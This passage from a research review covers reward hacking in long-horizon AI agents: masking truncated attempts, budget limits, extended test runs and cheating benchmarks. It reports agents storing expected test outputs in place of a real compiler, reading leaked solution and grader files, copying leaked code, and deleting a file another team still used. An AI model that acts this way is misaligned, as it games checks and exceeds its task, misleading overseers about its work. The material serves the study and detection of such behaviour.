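*ScienceIDE* gives more detailed evidence for masking. Geng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to repair defects in scientific simulation code. The instructions named the file, the line and the type of edit, but the agent had to work out what the code should compute. A checker then compiled the program, ran the simulation and gave a score from 0 to 1. If an attempt ran out of turns or tokens, the researchers kept its score in the group average but left the attempt out of the update.

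They compare a masked run with an unmasked one:

| | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.339, rising to 0.573, then 0.078 | 0.487 to 0.914 |
| Truncated attempts | 29% to 39% | 28.9% to 2.3% |
| Tokens per turn | 1,125 to 327 | 1,095 to 1,165 |
| Turns per attempt | 34.9 to 49.5 | 32.2 to 24.1 |

In their explanation, a truncated attempt gets a negative advantage whenever others in its group earn reward. The learner averaged its update over all tokens, so the longest attempts had the most weight. Without the mask, training made the text of truncated attempts less likely, and the agent began to write shorter turns. It then needed more turns, reached the 50-turn limit more often, and was penalized more often.

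Multiplying the last two rows of the table supports this account. Without the mask, a typical attempt shrank from about 39,000 tokens to 16,000, yet more attempts hit a limit. Oddly, if attempts averaged 49.5 turns and only 39% were truncated, the ones that finished must have averaged about 49 turns, unless the two figures count attempts differently.

The researchers also checked whether a mismatch between the model that generated the attempts and the model being trained could have caused the collapse. Two measures of this mismatch stayed normal while the reward fell, which makes this explanation less likely. But they compared only one masked run with one unmasked run, and the masked run started with a clearly higher reward. They did not estimate how much results vary between runs, so the table cannot show how often an unmasked run would collapse.

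With the mask on, scores also improved on tasks the agent had not trained on. The mean rose from 0.357 to 0.857 on 14 repairs to a plasma simulation, and from 0.286 to 0.571 on 21 repairs to an ocean model. Both comparisons are with the untrained model, so they do not show how much the mask contributed.

Geng and colleagues also switched off *DAPO*'s gradual length penalty after auditing its use in one run. It applied to 28% of attempts. Of 142 penalized cases, 119 were already failing, so the penalty mostly gave the agent a reason to fail sooner. It also applied to finished attempts with a perfect score about 64% of the time. For repairs like these, length partly reflects how hard the defect is to fix, and the penalty does not distinguish a difficult repair from wasted effort. The audit shows which attempts were penalized, but measuring the penalty's effect on learning would require comparing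 a run with it and a run without it.

### Exhausted budgets and broken servers

An attempt can also end because a container fails to start or a service crashes. *Maco-RL* trains one model on several types of task, and its rules treat such failures separately from exhausted budgets. In the table, $r$ is the score from checking the agent's work as it stands when the attempt ends:

| How the attempt ended | Type of task | Reward | In the average and the update? |
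|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | All | $r$ | Yes |
| Turns, tokens or time ran out | Bug fixing, terminal work, feature building | $0.8r$ | Yes |
| Turns, tokens or time ran out | Office assistance | 0 | Yes |
| Infrastructure failure | All | 0, for the record only | No |

Zhang and colleagues apply the harsher rule to office tasks because these tasks rarely need long interaction, so an agent that exceeds the limit may have been repeating tool calls or making invalid ones.

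They exclude infrastructure failures from both the average and the update. Suppose one of four attempts passes, two fail, and a server crash ends the fourth. Their learner compares each attempt with the average of the others. For a failed attempt, that average is 0.5 without the crash but 0.33 if the crash counts as a zero. Counting the crash would make a wrong patch look better than it was.

When an agent runs out of time, it can be hard to tell whether the agent or the infrastructure was at fault, because a slow server can use up the agent's time without crashing. *Maco-RL* counts a timeout as an exhausted budget, while *ScienceIDE* excludes infrastructure timeouts from the group it masks. Logging how much of each attempt the agent spent waiting for tools would help an engineer decide how to treat timeouts.

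For code and terminal tasks, *Maco-RL* gives 80% of the reward for the kind of accidental pass that *DeepSWE*'s developers warn about. Training still raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real software bugs, from the 70.2% of its starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, to 79.0%. Rewarding unfinished work therefore does not always make training collapse, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to show which rule is better.

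### Why masking may work differently for agents

When researchers masked truncated mathematics answers, answers tended to grow longer, and in one experiment more of them hit the limit. In *ScienceIDE*, attempts became shorter and almost all finished. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain these opposite results, but none of them tests those differences separately.

The explanation based on shorter turns has the most support. A model writing a single answer can respond to a length penalty only by writing less, which reduces truncation, while an agent can write less per turn and still run out of turns. The *ScienceIDE* logs fit this explanation, but they cover only one collapse. Repeating the unmasked run with a much higher turn limit would test it.

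Geng and colleagues argue that agents' longest attempts often involve the hardest repairs, whereas overlong mathematics answers often contain repeated text. If so, giving truncated attempts a score of zero punishes more useful work in agents than in mathematics. Letting a sample of truncated agent attempts continue past the limit would show how many would have succeeded.

A third possibility is that the agent became good enough to finish. The instructions told it where each defect was, and by the end of the masked run it needed about 24 of its 50 turns. A more skilled agent would be truncated less often under any scoring rule. The two sets of repairs also fit this explanation, since truncation fell more where training reward was higher. On the plasma simulation, reward reached 0.83 and truncation fell from 39.5% to 6.6%. On the ocean model, reward reached only 0.60 and truncation fell from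 34.1% to 23.8%.

The type of mask may matter too. *ScienceIDE* kept truncated attempts in the group average, which leaves a net push towards finishing. Repeating the run without them in the average would show how much this contributes.

*AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), which describes a web-research agent with 4 billion parameters, also supports filtering. Its developers discard failed attempts that exceed a set number of turns. Without this filter, performance got worse during training and the agent's behaviour became much less varied. They suggest that the agent had learned to avoid useful exploration because a penalty for one small error also applied to every correct step around it. The comparison shows that the filter helped, but it doesn't establish this explanation. The filter also introduces a bias, because a very long attempt can earn a positive advantage by succeeding but never a negative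 one by failing. As a result, nothing discourages the agent from running long.

### Raising the limit during training

Long attempts use a lot of compute, so some developers start with a low time limit and raise it as the agent improves. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, which can take about 12 hours. They stopped attempts after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. A judge model scored the code as it was at the timeout, so an unfinished reproduction still earned partial reward.

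| Stage | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.9 |
| After training with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| After training with a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| After training with a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

PaperBench is a benchmark of such reproductions. Its judge model is different from the one that supplied the training rewards, which makes it less likely that the agent merely learned to exploit the training judge. Each stage added both more training and more time, so the table does not isolate the effect of the longer time limit.

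In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the limit for a web-research agent from 25 turns to 50 and then 75, and its scores kept improving. They contrast this with a run that allowed 75 turns from the start, whose scores were similar at first and then declined. However, that run also trained the agent to match a stronger teacher model, which could have caused the decline. Another run with prolonged teacher guidance declined too, even though its limit was only 25 turns.

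*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, studies a different kind of length, the number of actions a solution needs, which it calls the "horizon". Its tasks follow the same rules and need the same reasoning, but some take more actions to complete. The extra actions alone made training unstable. Combining several actions into one, or dividing the goal into subgoals, made training more stable, and agents trained this way coped better with longer versions of the tasks. The results support simplifying the task, but they do not show that cutting off an unchanged task earlier would help.

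Raising the limit can make new set-up exploits possible, as a longer optimization horizon did in Farquhar and colleagues' camera gridworld. The exploit attempts recorded in *SWE-Marathon* took 30 to 40 steps or more, so a schedule like the one in *Long-MDR* would exceed that length in its second stage. The two papers use different tasks, though, and nobody appears to have measured exploit rates before and after such an increase. *KLong* and *Long-MDR* both report rising scores and tool use, but those measures would not reveal a new exploit. After raising a limit, an engineer can check for one by reading a sample of rewarded attempts that ran longer than the old limit.

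Longer training attempts can also teach an agent to spoil finished work. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained at different horizons, labelled from 4K to 16K. On one text-editor task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and the 16K agent in three of eight, although the 16K agent worked for almost twice as long. On another task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while fixing it. Eight attempts are too few to show that the success rates differ, but the failures resemble the aimless later edits that worried *DeepSWE*'s developers. The same persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from errors.

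Lowering the limit does not reliably prevent exploits that take only a few turns. In one early *Maco-RL* run, agents copied leaked reference code in 12% of all feature-building attempts and 43% of the rewarded ones. They found the code in places such as old build folders, and copying a file takes very little time. Zhang and colleagues responded by removing the leaked copies.

In their office tasks, the grading model was too lenient about invalid tool calls and gave a perfect score to one attempt in which the system had rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. Within two training steps, every office attempt in the batch contained rejected calls, and the reward collapsed. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and subtracted 0.1 for each formatting error, but performance deteriorated again. They then cut the limit from 150 turns to 50 and halved the token budget, and the reward collapsed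 a third time. Training became stable only after they ended each attempt at its first malformed call with a reward of zero. The shorter limit was clearly not enough to stabilize training, and the last change may not have been enough by itself either, because the earlier measures were still in place.

### Agents that know their remaining budget

Many agents are now told how much of their budget remains as they work. The system in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) updates the agent each time another 10% of the budget is used and tells it to finish at 90%. On text problems, if the agent still does not finish, the system submits its latest output, which may not be its best. Agents that receive these updates are time-aware in the sense used for the hopping robot, so they could in principle learn to behave differently near the end.

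Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents that saw their total and remaining budget of tokens, tool calls or steps on every turn. They compared eleven training objectives, most of which let the agent exceed its budget during training and adjusted the reward afterwards. One gave zero to any attempt that overspent, so an agent that would fail anyway loses no reward by continuing. Another gave such attempts −1, which makes failing within the budget score higher than failing beyond it.

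Agents trained with penalties for overspending succeeded within their budget much more often than agents trained on task success alone. The fixed penalty of −1 generally produced the best compliance, while a penalty that rose smoothly with overspending most often gave the highest success rate at a given budget. Penalties can therefore work for agents, despite the collapse in *ScienceIDE*. Seeing the budget may help an agent learn from a penalty, because the agent can connect the penalty to something in its input. The experiment does not test this, since even the agents trained on task success alone could see their budget.

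Without such training, models are poor at judging how much they can still do within their budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete attempts by five leading models in four environments. They then replayed each attempt up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In every environment, all five models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In attempts that eventually failed, the models typically recognized the failure only in the last fifth of the budget. Stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

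No published study appears to have measured whether agents cheat more as their budget runs out. It is plausible that they do, because an agent with two turns left may have time to weaken a test but not to make an honest repair. The hopping robot similarly dived when it had no time for another hop. However, an agent that close to its limit can no longer use an exploit that needs 30 steps of preparation.

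To test whether having little budget left makes an agent more likely to cheat, a tester could adapt the replay method of Lin and colleagues. The tester would replay an attempt up to the same turn several times, tell the agent each time that a different amount of budget remained, and compare how often its next actions were exploits. Counting exploits by turn would not settle this, because attempts that reach the last few turns are mostly the difficult ones, and an agent that is stuck may cheat however much budget it has left.

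## Testing a trained policy beyond its training limit

Training logs cover a policy's behavior only up to the episode limit, so to find out what it does after that, a tester has to stop training it and let it run longer. Pardo and colleagues ran their hopping robot for a million steps, and Zavidnyi and colleagues gave models trained at 8K tokens up to 64K, but both studies measured ability. Searching for exploits requires the same kind of run, but the tester must also compare the reward with a measure of the real goal that isn't part of the reward.

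### The extended run

The tester first freezes the policy so that it stops learning, then runs it from a fixed set of starting states for 1, 2 and 10 times the training limit, and for 100 times if there is enough compute. The tester then divides the record into windows as long as the training limit and plots the measured reward per step and the progress on the real goal per step for each window. An average over the whole run is less useful because it mixes a late change with everything before it. For example, a policy that earns 0.12 per step in the first window and 0.02 in the second averages 0.07, which looks like a moderate decline.

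The second measurement should come from a different instrument than the reward does. If a delivery robot's reward comes from a scanner, a person could count parcels at the destination, but another program reading the same scanner would not be an independent check.

The test is invalid if the software still enforces the old limit. With a limit of 100 steps, for example, a "1,000-step run" is really ten separate episodes, and every policy looks stable. A time-aware agent also needs a clock value for steps past the old limit. If the clock stays at zero, the hopping robot may treat every later step as its last and dive immediately. Such an agent needs two runs, one with the clock set to the longer limit and one with the clock held at a mid-episode value. An agent without a clock needs only one long run, because its first 100 steps already test it at the training limit.

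Runs that end early can distort the averages. If 90 of 100 robots fall before the last window, the remaining ten may still hop at full speed, and an average over only those ten would look excellent. The tester should count fallen robots as zero in every later window if the task is supposed to continue. For a task that is supposed to finish, the tester should instead record whether and when each run finished, because a robot isn't at fault for earning nothing after it completes the job.

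A clean result still leaves some risk. If a policy has the same chance $p$ of failing on every step, it gets through $n$ steps without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ten runs of 1,000 steps with no failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 steps. They would miss a failure that always occurs at step 5,000.

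### Telling an exploit from a failure

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 each time a parcel passes the scanner at a delivery desk, and staff separately count the parcels that arrive. The training limit is 100 steps. In the invented results below, the first number is the reward in a window and the second is the count of parcels delivered.

| Policy | Steps 1–100 | Steps 101–200 | Steps 901–1,000 |
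|---|---|---|---|
| Honest play | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Repeating exploit | 30 / 1 | 36 / 0 | 36 / 0 |
| Deferred cost | 12 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Failure in unfamiliar states | 10 / 10 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

The robot with the repeating exploit scans the same parcel over and over. Its reward stays high for as long as it runs, but almost no parcels arrive. The count of delivered parcels reveals this within the training limit, and the extended run also shows that the behaviour does not end on its own.

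In the delayed-harm example, the robot drops packaging in the aisle instead of taking it to a bin. This saves time, so within the training limit it scores higher on both measures than a robot that does the task as intended. Around step 150, the packaging blocks the aisle.

The last robot keeps going back to the nearest shelves after they run empty at about 120 steps. Those shelves never ran empty in training, so this is a failure to generalize rather than reward hacking.

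The curves for the last two robots are too similar to tell apart on the plot, but handing control to an honest policy at step 200 can distinguish them. If the honest policy also delivers only 2 parcels in the next window, the frozen policy's earlier behaviour damaged the warehouse. If it delivers its usual 10, the warehouse was fine and the frozen policy had not learned how to act in that state. The tester can also reverse the experiment by putting each frozen policy in a tidy warehouse with empty front shelves. The robot that littered will work normally for a while, assuming it can handle empty shelves, and the other will fail immediately.

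Sometimes delayed harm does not reduce the reward. If the robot overloads a conveyor belt behind the scanner and the belt eventually breaks, parcels still pass the scanner but none arrive. The later windows would show 12 / 0, as with a repeating exploit, and only the first window, at 12 / 12, would distinguish the two cases.

### Atari games without a cap

The 2019 paper *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde argued for removing the usual caps of 5 or 30 minutes on Atari episodes. A cap can give a strong agent and a much stronger one similar scores, because both are still playing when time runs out. It also hides agents that get stuck and stop making progress, because their episodes end at the cap like any others. Without a cap, those episodes might never end, so the paper proposed ending a game once the agent had gone five minutes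 without a reward.

That rule catches a stuck agent, but it would never have stopped the boat in CoastRunners, because an agent repeating an exploit keeps collecting rewards, and each reward resets the five-minute count.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) supplied the missing second measurement, a hidden performance score. It also introduced the Boat Race task that Çağatan and Zhao later gave to language models. In the original task, the track is a ring of eight tiles, four of them marked with arrows. Entering an arrow tile in the right direction earns 3, and every step costs 1. A full lap takes eight steps and earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$, while stepping onto one arrow tile and back off takes two steps and earns $3 - 2 = 1$, so both earn 0.5 per step.

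An extended run that recorded only reward would show identical flat lines for the two agents, whether it lasted 100 steps or 100,000. The hidden score counts progress round the track, so it rises by one per step for the agent that completes laps and stays near zero for the agent that doesn't.

### Visible and held-out tests for coding agents

A language model with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour during a long run, unlike a small control policy. It can read error messages, form a plan and try something new, so it may find an exploit in the ninth hour that it had not found in the first. Long evaluations are therefore more important for coding agents. Evaluators can easily add a second measurement by letting the agent run one set of tests while it works and holding back another.

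Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 programming tasks this way. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test checks one feature. The held-out tests combine features, as real use would. A visible test for a database might check that it can join two tables, and another that it can group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The reward hacking gap is the difference between the shares of tests passed:

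$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

The researchers argue that a genuine solution should have a gap of zero, because the specification already requires these combinations and the reference solution passes both sets.

Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests. On tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and held-out pass rates was 21 points. On tasks over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, with a program passing every visible test and no held-out ones. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. (The abstract gives 28 points without specifying that the figure is for the upper end of the distribution.) The relation is loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.21, and many large tasks had small gaps while some small tasks had fairly large ones.

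The most blatant case came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agent instead stored the expected results of the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the procedure for choosing between attempts used only the visible scores, so it kept the later attempt.

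Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent had written each feature separately, without the shared structure that would let the features work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say this was not deliberate reward hacking, although their measure counts it. An auditor would group this failure with that of the robot that had never seen an empty shelf.

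A gap can arise without any gaming. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others. Tests of single features then pass 95% of the time, tests that need four features pass 81%, and tests that need ten pass 60%. The gap between single-feature tests and held-out tests grows from 14 to 35 points as the held-out tests combine more features. Larger programs have more features to combine, so the gap should grow somewhat with program size even if the agent doesn't cheat.

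### Chains of tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts exploits directly. Agents do data processing, log analysis and similar work in an environment that records every command and file access. Fixed rules flag shortcuts such as reading the grader's files or inventing an intermediate result, so a correct run can still be flagged. Overall exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

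To study longer work, Thaman links up to seven tasks, each needing the output of the one before. Exploits were uncommon in chains of one or two tasks, somewhat more common in chains of three or four, and much more common at five, after which the rate levelled off. Length alone seems unlikely to explain a jump at five followed by a plateau. Thaman's explanation is that in each type of task, the agent can confirm that its honest work is right for the first four steps but not for the fifth, where the grader uses data the agent can't access.

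This reading is plausible, but it rests on little data. Each of the 13 models ran five chains at each length, making 65 chains per length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to roughly five chains. Putting the uncheckable step second in some chains and sixth in others would show whether the jump moves with it.

Thaman made a harder version of each task, which kept the same opportunities to cheat but raised the typical number of actions in an honest solution from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and two Claude models went from 0% to 1.2% and 1.8%. The increases for those two models are too small to be statistically significant separately, but increases in all 13 are unlikely to be due to chance. The harder versions also had more data, misleading files, and tighter limits on time and memory, any of which could also have raised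 exploit rates.

Thaman also protected the grading better without changing the tasks, for example by removing access to files the agent did not need. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Because the tasks were no shorter, the drop in exploits came from the better-protected grading.

### Attempts that earned nothing

*SWE-Marathon* has the longest tasks in these studies. Agents have two to ten hours and use 27 million tokens on average. The study ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each of 20 tasks, and a language model read all 1,300 records for signs of cheating. In 13.8% of runs the agent tried something that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2% (132 runs) it submitted work that contained one, but none of those submissions earned any reward.

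The hacking attempts used far fewer tokens than honest work, but some began very late. One agent stopped working honestly around step 513 and started producing output that matched the visible tests. Another did a lot of real work before it planned an exploit at step 1,505. A test capped at 500 steps would have recorded both agents as honest.

The zero reflects the defences more than the agents. Before release, the developers had other agents attack the tasks, and they fixed 12 exploits found this way. Some graders rebuild the tests from the specification at scoring time, so memorized answers no longer match. The developers describe their rates as lower bounds because the audit would have missed any exploit that left no trace in the record or the submission. If such an exploit had earned reward, it would look like an honest success.

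In the same records, agents sometimes repeated an identical command up to 877 times in a row. For several agents, the success rate fell as these runs of repeats grew longer. One widely used coding agent's rate dropped from 41.9% to 3.2%. A log of a looping exploit would also show long runs of repeated actions, but each repeat would earn reward.

### Does more time mean more cheating?

In each of these comparisons, something else changed along with task length, so we can't conclude from the results that longer tasks make agents cheat more.

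| Comparison | What got longer | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, by program size | The reference solution | Less visible testing for each line of code |
| Thaman, by chain length | The number of linked tasks | From the fifth task on, checks the agent cannot run |
| Thaman, standard and harder tasks | The honest solution | More data, misleading files, tighter limits |

In the tasks of Zhao and colleagues, the small programs average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while the large ones average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests. The number of visible tests per thousand lines therefore falls from about ten to just over one.

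Adding visible tests that combined features did not always narrow the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Limited visible testing therefore explains part of the pattern, and difficulty probably explains much of the rest.

The closest thing to an extended run is a record of the gap as an agent kept revising the same program. The task and tests stayed fixed while the amount of work increased. The typical gap never disappeared, and the largest gaps often grew. Under one of the three methods for choosing which version to revise, the typical gap stayed roughly flat, so extra work does not always widen it.

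Even in a clean comparison, longer runs give an agent more chances to cheat, so the share of runs with an exploit rises with length even if the agent's tendency to cheat stays the same. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of cheating on each step, it will cheat at least once in 9.5% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. Testers who report the share of runs with an exploit should therefore also report the rate per step.

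In practice, the chance of cheating at each step does not seem to be constant. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) recorded when agents first cheated on command-line tasks. Half of the first cheats came in the first quarter of the run, whereas a constant low chance per step would have put only about a quarter of them there. The exact shares are uncertain because the timing chart covers 160 runs, but the results table lists only 113 cheating runs under the same instructions. The early peak is probably due to the exploit used in this test, a leaked file that an agent could find while looking around at the start. Exploits that an agent turns to after honest work has failed would come later, as two did in *SWE-Marathon*.

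Roth and colleagues also found more cheating on harder tasks. But they defined difficulty by how long models took to solve a task honestly, and put tasks that no model solved in the hardest group, so the result cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

To separate the effect of length from those of difficulty and weak checking, an experiment could take one task with a fixed set of checks and make it longer by adding routine work of the same kind, such as converting 10, 100 or 1,000 similar files, each with its own test. If cheating per file stayed level as the number of files grew, the effect in the other studies would come from difficulty and weak checking rather than length.

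### How cheating changes a time horizon

Whether an exploit counts as a success or a failure also affects the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve of success against the logarithm of task length and finds where it crosses 50%.

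Thaman writes that an agent that cheats on these tasks gets a higher score, because the test software does not check for cheating. METR does check for it, and reported in June 2025 that recent models were reward hacking. In its standard estimates, METR counts a run as a failure when it detects cheating.

An invented example shows what depends on that rule. Each row describes 100 attempts:

| Task length | Honest success | Success by cheating | Failure |
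|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75 | 3 | 22 |
| 2 hours | 62 | 8 | 30 |
| 4 hours | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| 8 hours | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| 16 hours | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The model's horizon is 4 hours if cheating counts as failure, 16 hours if it counts as success, and about 6 hours if the tester throws out the runs with cheating.

Only 14 in 100 attempts at 4-hour tasks are in dispute, but counting them as successes quadruples the estimated horizon. With cheating counted as success, the success rate falls by only about 7 points each time the task length doubles, so a 14-point difference shifts the horizon by about two doublings. The choice of rule would matter much less for a model whose success rate fell steeply with task length. Counting cheating as success can also make the horizon grow when a new model cheats more on long tasks but has no more skill.

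None of the three rules measures the agent's true ability. An agent that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate its ability. Discarding the run assumes that the agent would have done as well on it as on the remaining attempts, which overestimates its ability if it cheats mainly when stuck. Closing the exploit and rerunning those attempts avoids both problems. If that isn't practical, the lenient and strict estimates give a range.

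### Cheating rates of current models

For models from the middle of 2026, the test by Roth and colleagues has the advantage that it detects cheating without a judge. They took 89 existing command-line tasks and placed a folder with the solution and the grader's tests within the agent's reach. Software records any access to those files. They ran five models under instructions that ranged from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder:

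| Model | No warning | General warning not to cheat | Explicit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is the most realistic, since a designer who knew about the flaw would fix it. A general warning cut the cheating rate roughly in half for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more with the warning than without it.

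The test counts every access to the files, whatever the agent does next. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. A user might not call that cheating. But the software detects only the planted exploit, so an agent that found another one would count as honest.

In December 2026, news outlets reported much lower rates for the newest models. The rates all come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched that month. Its reward hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)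 gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In the headlines, "far less" meant less than rival companies' models, not less than last year's. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 15.9% come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether the rate fell. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan's definition also covers overstepping a boundary, as when an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A test that uses a leaked answer file measures something narrower.

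Another result from Roth and colleagues shows how much the choice of test matters. They ran four of their five models on two older benchmarks. The models cheated 78% to 100% of the time on one, whose tests contradict the task description so that only a cheat can pass, and at most 2% of the time on the other. The models' ranking also changed with the test, with GLM-5.2 cheating most often of the four on the leaked files and least often on the contradictory tests.

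The instructions and the agent's earlier experience also affect how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anything from other agents. After agents had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions.

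Vaid studied groups, but a single agent on a long job also builds up a history, which may include its own successful shortcuts. If that history has the same effect, the agent would cheat more often late in a run even when the later tasks are no harder than the early ones. To check this, a tester can adapt the extended run by giving an agent a series of similar tasks and, at several points, also giving the next task to a fresh copy with no history. If the agent with the history cheats more than the fresh copy on the same task, the earlier part of the run caused the difference.
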